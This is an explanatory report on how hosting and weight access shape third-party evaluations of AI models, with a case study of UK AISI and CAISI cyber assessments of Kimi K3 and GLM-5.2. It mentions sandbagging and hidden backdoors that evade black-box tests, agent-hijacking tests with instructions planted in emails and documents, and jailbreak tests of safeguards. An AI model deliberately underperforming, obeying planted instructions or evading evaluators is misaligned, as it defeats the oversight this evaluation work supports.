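# How hosting and access to weights decide which tests outsiders can run on an AI model

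## How outside evaluators reach a model and what each test needs

In an outside evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI model. These organisations, known as third-party evaluators, include METR, which measures how well AI agents handle substantial general-purpose tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Governments also run evaluators, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October 2026). In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gave three purposes for outside evaluations: to confirm a developer's own results, to check them by independent methods, and to add expertise.

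*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from the Royal United Services Institute, lists four common kinds of assessment. Dangerous capability assessments test whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm. Propensity assessments look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Safeguard tests attack a model's protections, and human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a malicious person with a real task.

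Which tests an evaluator can run depends on how they reach the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds the weights can run, inspect and change it. Everyone else sends text to somebody else's computer and works with the output. The owner of that computer decides which version of the model runs, what filters are applied, how many requests are allowed per minute and who keeps the record.

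### Six routes to a model

The **chat product**, the website or app that ordinary users open, gives evaluators the least access. The developer picks the version and can replace it overnight. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users usually cannot see) and system-level safeguards, which are filters and classifiers around the model rather than refusals trained into its weights. The developer also caps the number of messages and keeps the logs, leaving the evaluator with only a transcript.

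A **public API** lets a program send text to the model and receive its output, so an evaluator can run thousands of questions from a script and connect the model to their own tools. The developer still holds all four controls, though it usually publishes more about the version. Even so, a version name can mislead. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" have gone to the model "gpt-5.6-sol" since July 2026, and OpenAI chooses which model the name refers to. Developers also retire versions. OpenAI announced that it would shut down "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" on 10 August 2026, after which nobody outside the company could repeat a test on it.

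Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that on the commercial version of a model, guardrails can hide the true ceiling of its abilities and rate limits can keep results from reaching statistical significance. Rate limits matter because the precision of a result depends on the number of attempts. If a model passes a task about half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 attempts and 1.6 after 1,000.

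A **developer-run endpoint with special settings** is a separate address on the developer's servers, opened for an evaluator and often before release. The developer and the evaluator negotiate which version of the model it serves and with what settings and safeguards. The developer may switch off the classifiers, raise the rate limits, or offer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may also reveal the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which public endpoints often hide or summarise. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the safeguards' design. The developer still runs the servers, so it can log every prompt. The model may also change before launch, in which case the evaluator has tested a version the public never receives.

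A **third-party host** is a company that runs a model it did not make. Many hosts may compete to serve an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The host chooses the copy of the weights, the software that runs them, any filters, the speed limits and the logging policy. Neither the developer nor the evaluator directly controls these choices. Some hosts also serve closed models under agreement with the developer. Microsoft's Azure, for example, has offered fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights) of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

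With **self-hosted weights**, the evaluator downloads the model and runs it on hardware they control. They can keep the same version for years, and no one else sees the test questions. Only the hardware limits how fast they can run tests, but that limit is serious for the largest models. The download includes the model's trained-in refusals but not the developer's filters, so the only filters in the test are those the evaluator adds.

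The last arrangement is **embedded access**, where an outside evaluator works inside the developer's organization with access to internal systems. The developer still controls the model version, safeguards, computing budget and logs. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator may see all of them, including versions that never go on sale.

### Matching tests to access

Writers on the subject sort access to the model itself into three grades. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some control, such as fine-tuning, or a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access gives full access to the weights and internal computations. The table below lists six kinds of test, the least access each one needs, and the other factors that determine whether its results are any good.

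| Kind of test | What the evaluator does | Least access that will do | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmark | Puts a fixed set of questions and marks the replies | Public API; token probabilities if the scoring rule uses them | A version that stays fixed; enough calls to repeat the test |
| Long agent task | Gives the model tools and a goal, then lets it work through many steps | Public API that supports tools | High rate limits; time to build and debug the set-up; raw chain of thought |
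| Safeguard testing | Tries to obtain forbidden help despite refusals and filters | The hosted product or API with its real filters on | Classifier scores; a switch for each filter |
| Maximum capability | Removes refusals and searches for the best prompts, tools and settings | Special endpoint with a helpful-only version and filters off, or the weights | Weeks of work; ideally fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning test | Trains the model further on chosen data, then measures it again | A fine-tuning service that accepts the data, or the weights | Training data and computing power |
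| Inspection of internal activations | Records or alters the numbers inside the model while it runs | The weights, or an interface that exposes activations | Specialist staff and software |

Maximum capability is the hardest property to measure from outside. The evaluator wants an upper bound, but a low score can have several causes that look alike in the final output: the model can't do the task, it refused, a filter intervened, or the evaluator's prompts were poor. Ruling out the last three is called elicitation. Charnock and colleagues point out that the chain of thought helps distinguish a refusal from a true limit. It can also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, if the model writes down its reasons. If it doesn't, tests on open models suggest that probes of the internal activations may help, but these require far deeper access.

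To test whether safeguards protect the public from a model, by contrast, an evaluator has to attack the version the public uses, with its filters running. The evaluator can then turn the filters off one at a time to see which ones blocked the attacks.

### Scoring an answer by its probability

Even the humblest row of the table, the question-and-answer benchmark, can depend on the endpoint. Many multiple-choice tests never ask the model to write anything. As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out, the evaluator feeds in the question followed by each possible answer and reads off how probable the model finds that answer. The score of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

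score(*y*) = Σ log p(token | *x* and the preceding tokens of *y*)

summed over the answer's tokens, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. With *k* options this takes at most *k* calls.

Take the question "Which gas do plants take up for photosynthesis?" with two options, "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide", and some invented probabilities. Suppose "oxygen" is a single token with probability 0.30. "Carbon" has probability 0.28, and once "carbon" is in place, "dioxide" follows with probability 0.90. In natural logarithms:

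| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.28, then 0.90 | −1.27 − 0.11 = −1.38 | −0.69 |

The plain sum picks "oxygen", which is wrong. Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so longer answers tend to score lower. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this. The right answer then scores −0.69 against −1.20 for "oxygen", and the model is marked correct. The evaluator can make this correction, or report both figures, because the endpoint returned the log-probabilities.

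Now suppose the endpoint returns only text, and the most likely first token is "The", at 0.35. The reply is then a sentence such as "The gas that plants take up is carbon dioxide", and the evaluator sees neither the 0.28 nor the 0.90. The evaluator could try to estimate the probabilities by asking the question 1,000 times with unaltered random sampling and counting how the replies begin. About 300 would start with "oxygen" and about 252 with "carbon dioxide", a gap of 48 with a standard error of about 23. A thousand calls would barely be enough to show which option is more likely, while direct scoring took two. An option with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in the 1,000 replies.

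When an API doesn't supply log-probabilities, evaluators list all the options in the prompt, ask for a letter or number, and mark the reply. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes such a change to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The benchmark's published scoring relied on log-probabilities that OpenAI and other API providers no longer supplied.

In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) used both scoring methods on 1,500 new questions in graduate-level mathematics, each with three options. They scored five open-weight models by length-normalised log-likelihood. They could not get token probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they listed the options, required a number in a fixed format, and marked any other reply as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 90.9%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored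 89.4%. The 1.5-point gap could reflect the different scoring methods as well as the different models, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

The change of method can shift a score by far more than 1.5 points. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, when it saw each answer option on its own, and 93% when the prompt listed all of them. Both runs used likelihoods, so the whole increase came from showing the options together. Some questions can't be answered without comparing the options. For example, whether a puppy "has the greatest mass" depends on whether the other options are lizards or elephants. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% of ARC Challenge is like this.

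The text-only test is not necessarily worse. Borchmann prefers to show the options in nearly all such benchmarks, partly because evaluators can then get comparable scores from closed APIs. Raimondi and colleagues defend likelihood scoring because it gives the same result every time and needs no program to extract an answer from a conversational reply. It also works on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Likelihood scoring stops a model from reasoning before it answers, which may or may not be an advantage, depending on what the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators cannot treat a difference between scores from the two methods as a difference in ability.

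Some endpoints return more than bare text but less than full probabilities. The *API Model Backend* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, the standard open-source test program, explains that the program supports likelihood tasks only on "completion" endpoints, which continue a given text, and not on the chat endpoints that most products now use. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* adds that the evaluator needs the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and an endpoint with an "echo" setting, which returns probabilities for text that the evaluator supplied. Echo is necessary because probabilities for the model's own output are not enough to score an arbitrary answer.

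Even log-probabilities are not always available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get log-probabilities with the reasoning effort set to "none", but lost them when requesting structured output. These are users' reports, not a specification, but they suggest that an evaluator may have to turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities, and would then be measuring a weaker configuration of the model.

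Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because researchers have used those returned by an API to work out details of a model's architecture that companies treat as trade secrets, such as the width of its hidden layers.

### The levels AL1 to AL3

Token probabilities are one of many things a developer can grant or refuse, and until recently evaluators had no common way to report which ones they had received. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting this with Access Levels, which combine three aspects of access: access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed for the evaluation. Each level includes everything in the level below.

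| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box API; checkpoints from training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning without content filters; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits (raw token scores); fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to classifiers |
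| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics included; model specification; domains of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of contents; how the developer selected and filtered the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data access; inference settings | Design of the agent software around the model |
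| Developer's own tests | Assertions about what they found | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; results on how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

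They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the result. A public API without helpful-only versions or a way to turn off the classifiers falls short of AL1, as does any hurried test. The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, the authors knew of no developer that had given more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed private arrangements that gave evaluators more time or access.

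Evaluators need both enough time and deep enough access, because more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. With one to three weeks, they can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but they usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. Internal documents are of little use to a team that has no time to read them. Log-probabilities help a little, because each call returns more information and the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may go undetected however many weeks an evaluator spends sending prompts, and some researchers consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit for reasons like this.

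Papers already use the labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. If an evaluator reports only "AL1 access", readers can't tell whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning, so listing the actual permissions is safer.

### Depth on more than one scale

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative levels, each including the one before. It defines "outside-the-box" access as a separate category that covers training data, source code, documentation, logs, helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning. Because the two are separate, an evaluator can have extensive access of one kind and none of the other.

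Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read every activation, compute gradients and fine-tune with any objective, which is all the access to the model's internals that AL3 calls for. The download may not include the training data, the developer's test reports or the earlier checkpoints, so the same person may lack items that belong to AL1. They can make up for some of this, for example by fine-tuning the refusals away to produce their own helpful-only version, but they cannot reconstruct the training data by fine-tuning.

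Evaluators also can't tell from the weights alone how a hosted product behaves. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, or trained network, from the system, which adds an interface, filters and a setting in which people use it. Suppose a self-hosted model complies with 40 out of 100 harmful requests, and the developer's own service runs the same weights behind a classifier that stops 38 of those 40. An evaluator with the weights would report 40%, and one with API access would report 2%. Both would be right, but neither could have worked out the other's figure. The 40% applies to anyone who runs the weights on suitable hardware, while the 2% applies to the service's customers and may change when the developer adjusts the classifier.

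With closed models too, deeper access does not make every test possible. A special endpoint with the filters off normally counts as deeper access than a chat account, and it is the right access for testing dangerous capabilities. But an evaluator with only this endpoint cannot test whether the filters work.

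## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: one model tested before its weights were released, one after

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. In the launch announcement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Moonshot offered the model through its website, apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It released them that day. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had already published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

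CAISI had just assessed a comparable model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai, another Beijing company, released with its weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026) completed that assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The 21-page assessment covers mathematics, software, science, cyber capability, safeguards and agent security, while the K3 assessment is a single web page about cyber capability. The two cases differ in time as well as hosting. CAISI spent up to 22 days on GLM-5.2, but the agencies had at most a week with K3 unless Moonshot gave them access before the launch.

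### The "hosting setup"

UK AISI and CAISI wrote that they ran "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not identify those specifics, list the tests they left out, or say how they accessed the model. Moonshot's public API is the obvious candidate, but a private arrangement with the company would be equally consistent with their statement.

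One possible reason is confidentiality, since whoever runs the server can read the test questions. Both agencies had avoided developers' servers when they tested other open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the agency queried neither Z.ai's API nor any other company's. UK AISI followed a similar rule in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study from earlier in July, and announced there that it would test K3 "on this same basis" once the weights were out. None of the private tests that CAISI used on GLM-5.2 appears in the K3 assessment. However, confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the agencies describe the K3 tests as a small set of "public and private benchmarks", so they were willing to run at least some private material on the hosted model.

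Capacity and speed are also possible reasons. One of the two tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the agencies made ten attempts, so that test alone could have used a billion tokens. Shortly before the weights came out, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, described access as "spotty" and the model as slow and heavy in its token use. Moonshot had also launched K3 with maximum thinking effort as the default, which would have made each request slower, and planned to add lower settings later. This evidence is thin because it consists of one commentator's impression and a product setting, with no published rate limit, and the agencies did finish ten long attempts.

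If the agencies had access to K3 only through a server, they could not check that the model they tested was the one Moonshot released four days later.

### The two tests

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task is built on a real vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to develop an exploit, a working attack on the vulnerability, and earns credit for each of 16 graded capabilities it demonstrates. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. A model's score is the share of the available credit it earns, so a model can score well above zero without completing a full exploit.

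The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. It represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack path has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with initial access to the network and works alone until it finishes or runs out of tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
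| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Most of these figures come from UK AISI and CAISI. The 76% average for the US models is from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the zero for GLM-5.2 is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

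The US models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that the tests would measure maximum capability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyber tasks, so refusals did not lower its score, and the comparison is fair on that point. The agencies did not report whether Moonshot ran any filters around the hosted model, but if it did, the filters did not block the tests.

The size of the gap depends a lot on which US models K3 is compared with. Shen notes that the models in the 76% average are unnamed. Earlier that month, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also with system-level safeguards off. K3 scored 32%, about six points below Opus 4.8. That comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in its own assessment and 24.4% in the K3 assessment. CAISI gave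 the earlier score a standard error of 0.9 points. If the later score had a similar error, chance alone would rarely produce a three-point difference, so the agencies may have changed the set-up between the two runs.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the steps on The Last Ones are not equal units of work. A model that averages step 17 has not necessarily done 60% of the work of one that averages step 28.5.

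K3's single completed attempt is in some ways the firmest result in the assessment, because slow servers or poor prompts could have hidden some of K3's ability but could not have produced a false success. The agencies concluded from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The result applies only to an easy target, because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off security alerts, and a path that its designers built in for the attacker to find.

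### How much ten attempts can show

K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different from 10%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. Under the exact binomial method, the lower end of that range is the true rate at which K3 would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once.

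With one success in ten, the lower end is the rate *p* at which the chance of one or more successes is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is the rate at which the chance of no more than one success is 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 44.5%

For 0 of 41, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves (1 − *p*)⁴¹ = 0.025. The same method gives these intervals:

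| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| A leading US model completes it: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| The best US model completes it: 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 achieves arbitrary code execution: 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 8.6% |

The width of K3's interval matters to a defender because attackers can try more than once. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. That chance is 2.5% if K3's success rate is at the lower end of the interval and 99.7% if it is at the upper end.

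The completion counts alone are moderate evidence of a gap between the models, even though the intervals for 1 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap between 26% and 45%. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small counts directly, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 1 against 6 and 0.02 for 1 against 7. The ExploitBench result is much stronger evidence. If K3 and the leading models had the same rate of arbitrary code execution, a split of 0 of 41 against 20 of 41 would be extremely unlikely.

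All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and share one success rate. Ten attempts on one network come fairly close to this if the hosting was stable, but an outage or slow period on the server could have spoiled several attempts at once. The intervals also apply only to that network, and K3 might do better or worse on another. The assumption fits ExploitBench less well, because its 41 vulnerabilities vary in difficulty and are all in the same software, V8. If K3 lacks one skill that every full exploit of V8 requires, the 41 failures are closer to a single observation, and the 8.6% upper bound is a poor guide to how K3 would do against other software.

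### One score from several benchmarks

The agencies also placed K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, next to models that had taken different sets of tests. To do this they used an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI gives the formula in the appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

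pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of models' results on tasks. A task that few models solve gets a high difficulty, so a low raw score doesn't count against a model tested only on hard tasks. The method also works when the table has gaps. CAISI used it to estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a benchmark for which CAISI had results on only some of the tasks.

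CAISI then scales the abilities, as chess ratings do, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a lead of *D* points multiplies them by 10^(*D*/400). For example, a model that solves a certain task 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9 and solves the task 53% of the time. At 800 points higher, the odds are 100 to 9 and the success rate is 92%.

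K3's position on this chart came from ExploitBench alone, and The Last Ones did not enter into it. The agencies point out that this gives K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models, whose scores rest on more tasks from more areas of cyber security. If the difficulties are already known, the standard error of a model's ability is

SE(θ) = 1 / √Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model attempted. Each new task makes the sum larger and the error smaller. One unit of θ equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

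As a simplified example, suppose a model has a 32% chance of passing each task, and every task is graded pass or fail. With 41 tasks, the sum is 41 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 8.9. This gives a standard error of 0.33, or 58 points, and a 95% interval of about 114 points either way. The GLM-5.2 assessment also used CTF-Archive, a cyber benchmark of 285 security puzzles. Adding those at the same success rate would shrink the interval to about 40 points either way. The agencies' actual intervals will differ because ExploitBench gives partial credit and the task difficulties are estimates.

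More browser exploits would also narrow the interval, but the formula would still give each model a single ability for all cyber tasks, and real models are better at some of these tasks than others. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 was 16.5 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 4.9 points ahead of it on CTF-Archive. An evaluator who had only ExploitBench would have put Mythos Preview far ahead, rather than roughly level with GPT-5.5 as CTF-Archive alone would suggest. K3's abilities might be equally uneven, and its interval does not account for that, however wide it is.

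### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers

For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. Such compression can weaken a model, as can a configuration mistake, so CAISI reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced those scores. This gave it good reason to believe that a low score on another test reflected the model rather than how CAISI ran it.

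The table compares the coverage of the two assessments.

| | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Downloaded weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Not specified |
| Cyber | ExploitBench; CTF-Archive | ExploitBench; The Last Ones |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private); SWE-Bench Verified | None |
| Science and knowledge | FrontierScience; GPQA Diamond | None |
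| Mathematics | Three sets of competition problems | None |
| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks; an automated search for new ones | None |
| Safeguards | Malicious cyber requests; sensitive biology questions; refusals during exploit tasks | Whether safeguards stopped the cyber tests |

In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave the model a simulated workspace and planted instructions in the workspace's emails, calendar events and documents to see whether these would divert it from the user's task. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for better attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US models.

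To test safeguards, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests and a set of sensitive biology questions, first without and then with public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests with and without jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where nothing in the instructions sounded malicious. It also answered more of the biology questions than the US models did.

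Only that last result has a counterpart for K3. The agencies found that K3's safeguards also allow help with exploit development. If CAISI had run only the exploit tasks on GLM-5.2, readers would not have learned that the model refuses most openly malicious requests. The joint assessment does not show whether K3 does too.

Almost none of the tests missing from the K3 assessment needs the weights. CAISI ran the same categories of test on the closed US models over cloud APIs. It also chose not to fine-tune GLM-5.2, inspect its activations or strip out its refusals, all of which the weights would have allowed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The weights gave CAISI control over the version, the settings, the speed and the record of its test questions. It warned that the same tests on Z.ai's API might give different results, particularly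 for security and safeguards.

K3 is harder to self-host. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each, so the weights alone take about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Agencies with large cloud budgets can run a model this large, but many smaller evaluators can't. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the same month that Moonshot released it with open weights.

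### Do the tests understate open models?

Some critics think UK AISI's cyber tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. They argue that K3 writes unusually long reasoning, so it may have used up its 100 million tokens on The Last Ones while still making progress. They also say the evaluators spent too little effort finding the prompts and settings that suit each model.

UK AISI partly agrees, writing in its July study of open-weight models that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability because it did not pursue specific elicitation or optimisation. The study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was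 nearly seven months older. UK AISI concluded that open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If its set-up did underestimate the open models, the true gap was smaller.

Prompts and token limits can both affect test results. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. In 2026 AISI published research showing that higher token limits change both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

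Two results also suggest that token limits were not the main problem for GLM-5.2. UK AISI repeated the short tasks on its full set of 96 with 50 million tokens, twenty times the original allowance, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, whereas a model that ran out of tokens would more likely have kept making progress until it reached the limit.

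GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on the long simulated attacks than on the short tasks. Jack Clark offers a different explanation for this in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). He thinks open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well to unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the makers of open models. UK AISI is more cautious and treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It says a model could stall because it lacks cyber skill or because it has difficulty sustaining a long plan.

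An evaluator with K3's weights could settle much of this by raising the token limit, tuning the prompts and checking whether the average moves beyond step 17. If it stayed there, Clark's explanation would look more plausible. A large rise would suggest that the July result reflected the set-up as much as the model. The elicitation problem is unlikely to explain the whole gap on ExploitBench, where K3 managed no full exploits and the leading models averaged 20. UK AISI used the word "slightly" to describe the problem's effect, although it was writing about other models and other tests.

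### What became of "preliminary"

UK AISI and CAISI use the word "preliminary" in their title, their main findings and the caption of their capability chart. AISI's blog keeps the word in the title but not in the one-line summary beneath it, which says only that K3 trails the leading US closed models on cyber capability.

TechInformed called the assessment preliminary and reported that the hosting arrangement had restricted the choice of tests. Shen, in the South China Morning Post, opened with the finding that K3 "trails far behind" its American rivals and presented it as a challenge to Washington's worries about Chinese AI. The opening did not mention that the result was provisional. A Semafor column, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, said more bluntly that K3 "doesn't hold a candle" to the top models at finding vulnerabilities.

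By the time Moonshot released the weights, the caveat had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that an independent test had found K3's cyber capabilities far behind the frontier. It credited the test to "the UK's Cyber Institute" and left out the American agency. It also suggested that the gap might be a sign of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two selected tests from a single week are weak evidence of how Moonshot trained its model. The caveat was most useful once the weights were released, because evaluators could then run the tests that the agencies had left out.

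Neither agency appears to have published a fuller assessment since. UK AISI had said it would test K3 once the weights were public, but as of 25 November 2026 its blog listed nothing on the model after the joint assessment of 23 July. The agencies updated the assessment's page on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights were released, and it still describes the results as preliminary. They may have done further tests without publishing them.

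Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. The company again launched the model on its own service first and promised the weights for 4 November, so outside evaluators faced another wait of nearly two weeks before they could run it themselves.

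## One open-weight model on several companies' servers

An evaluator needs a lot of hardware to run a large open-weight model. The accelerators (specialised chips) that run such models often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a standard server holds eight. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives that Moonshot model's download size as 594 gigabytes. It barely fits in one server, leaving 46 gigabytes for working memory. Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, needs at least 18 of these accelerators, and so three servers. A new model may also need changes to the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests.

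Many evaluators therefore rent from a third-party host and pay by the token. The developer's own API would also save them the hardware, but it would expose private test questions to the developer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for each open model METR has to find a host that runs it stably and correctly and keeps no data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

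Speed is another reason to consider hosts other than the developer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models and hosts, measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard endpoint for Kimi K2 Thinking and about 50 on its "turbo" endpoint. At those speeds, a 50,000-token chain of thought would take about an hour and 44 minutes on the standard endpoint and 17 minutes on the turbo one.

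### What CAISI wanted from a host

The US government has looked for hosts too. On 24 February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, asked companies whether they could run open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. This request, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), was market research, but NIST planned to award a contract by the end of June. It published a longer list of requirements on 10 March. NIST gave few reasons for these requirements, so the right-hand column below gives the likely ones.

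| Requirement | Why an evaluator would want it |
|---|---|
| Hosting within the first few business days after a model's release | Results arrive while people are deciding whether to use the model |
| A validation checklist to test that the host serves models correctly | A low score reflects the model and not the host |
| Rapid scaling, without CAISI reserving all the capacity in advance | Long agent tests need many simultaneous requests, but only for a few days |
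| No retention of data | Private questions stay private |
| Prompting without a chat template (added in March) | The evaluator controls the exact text that the model reads |
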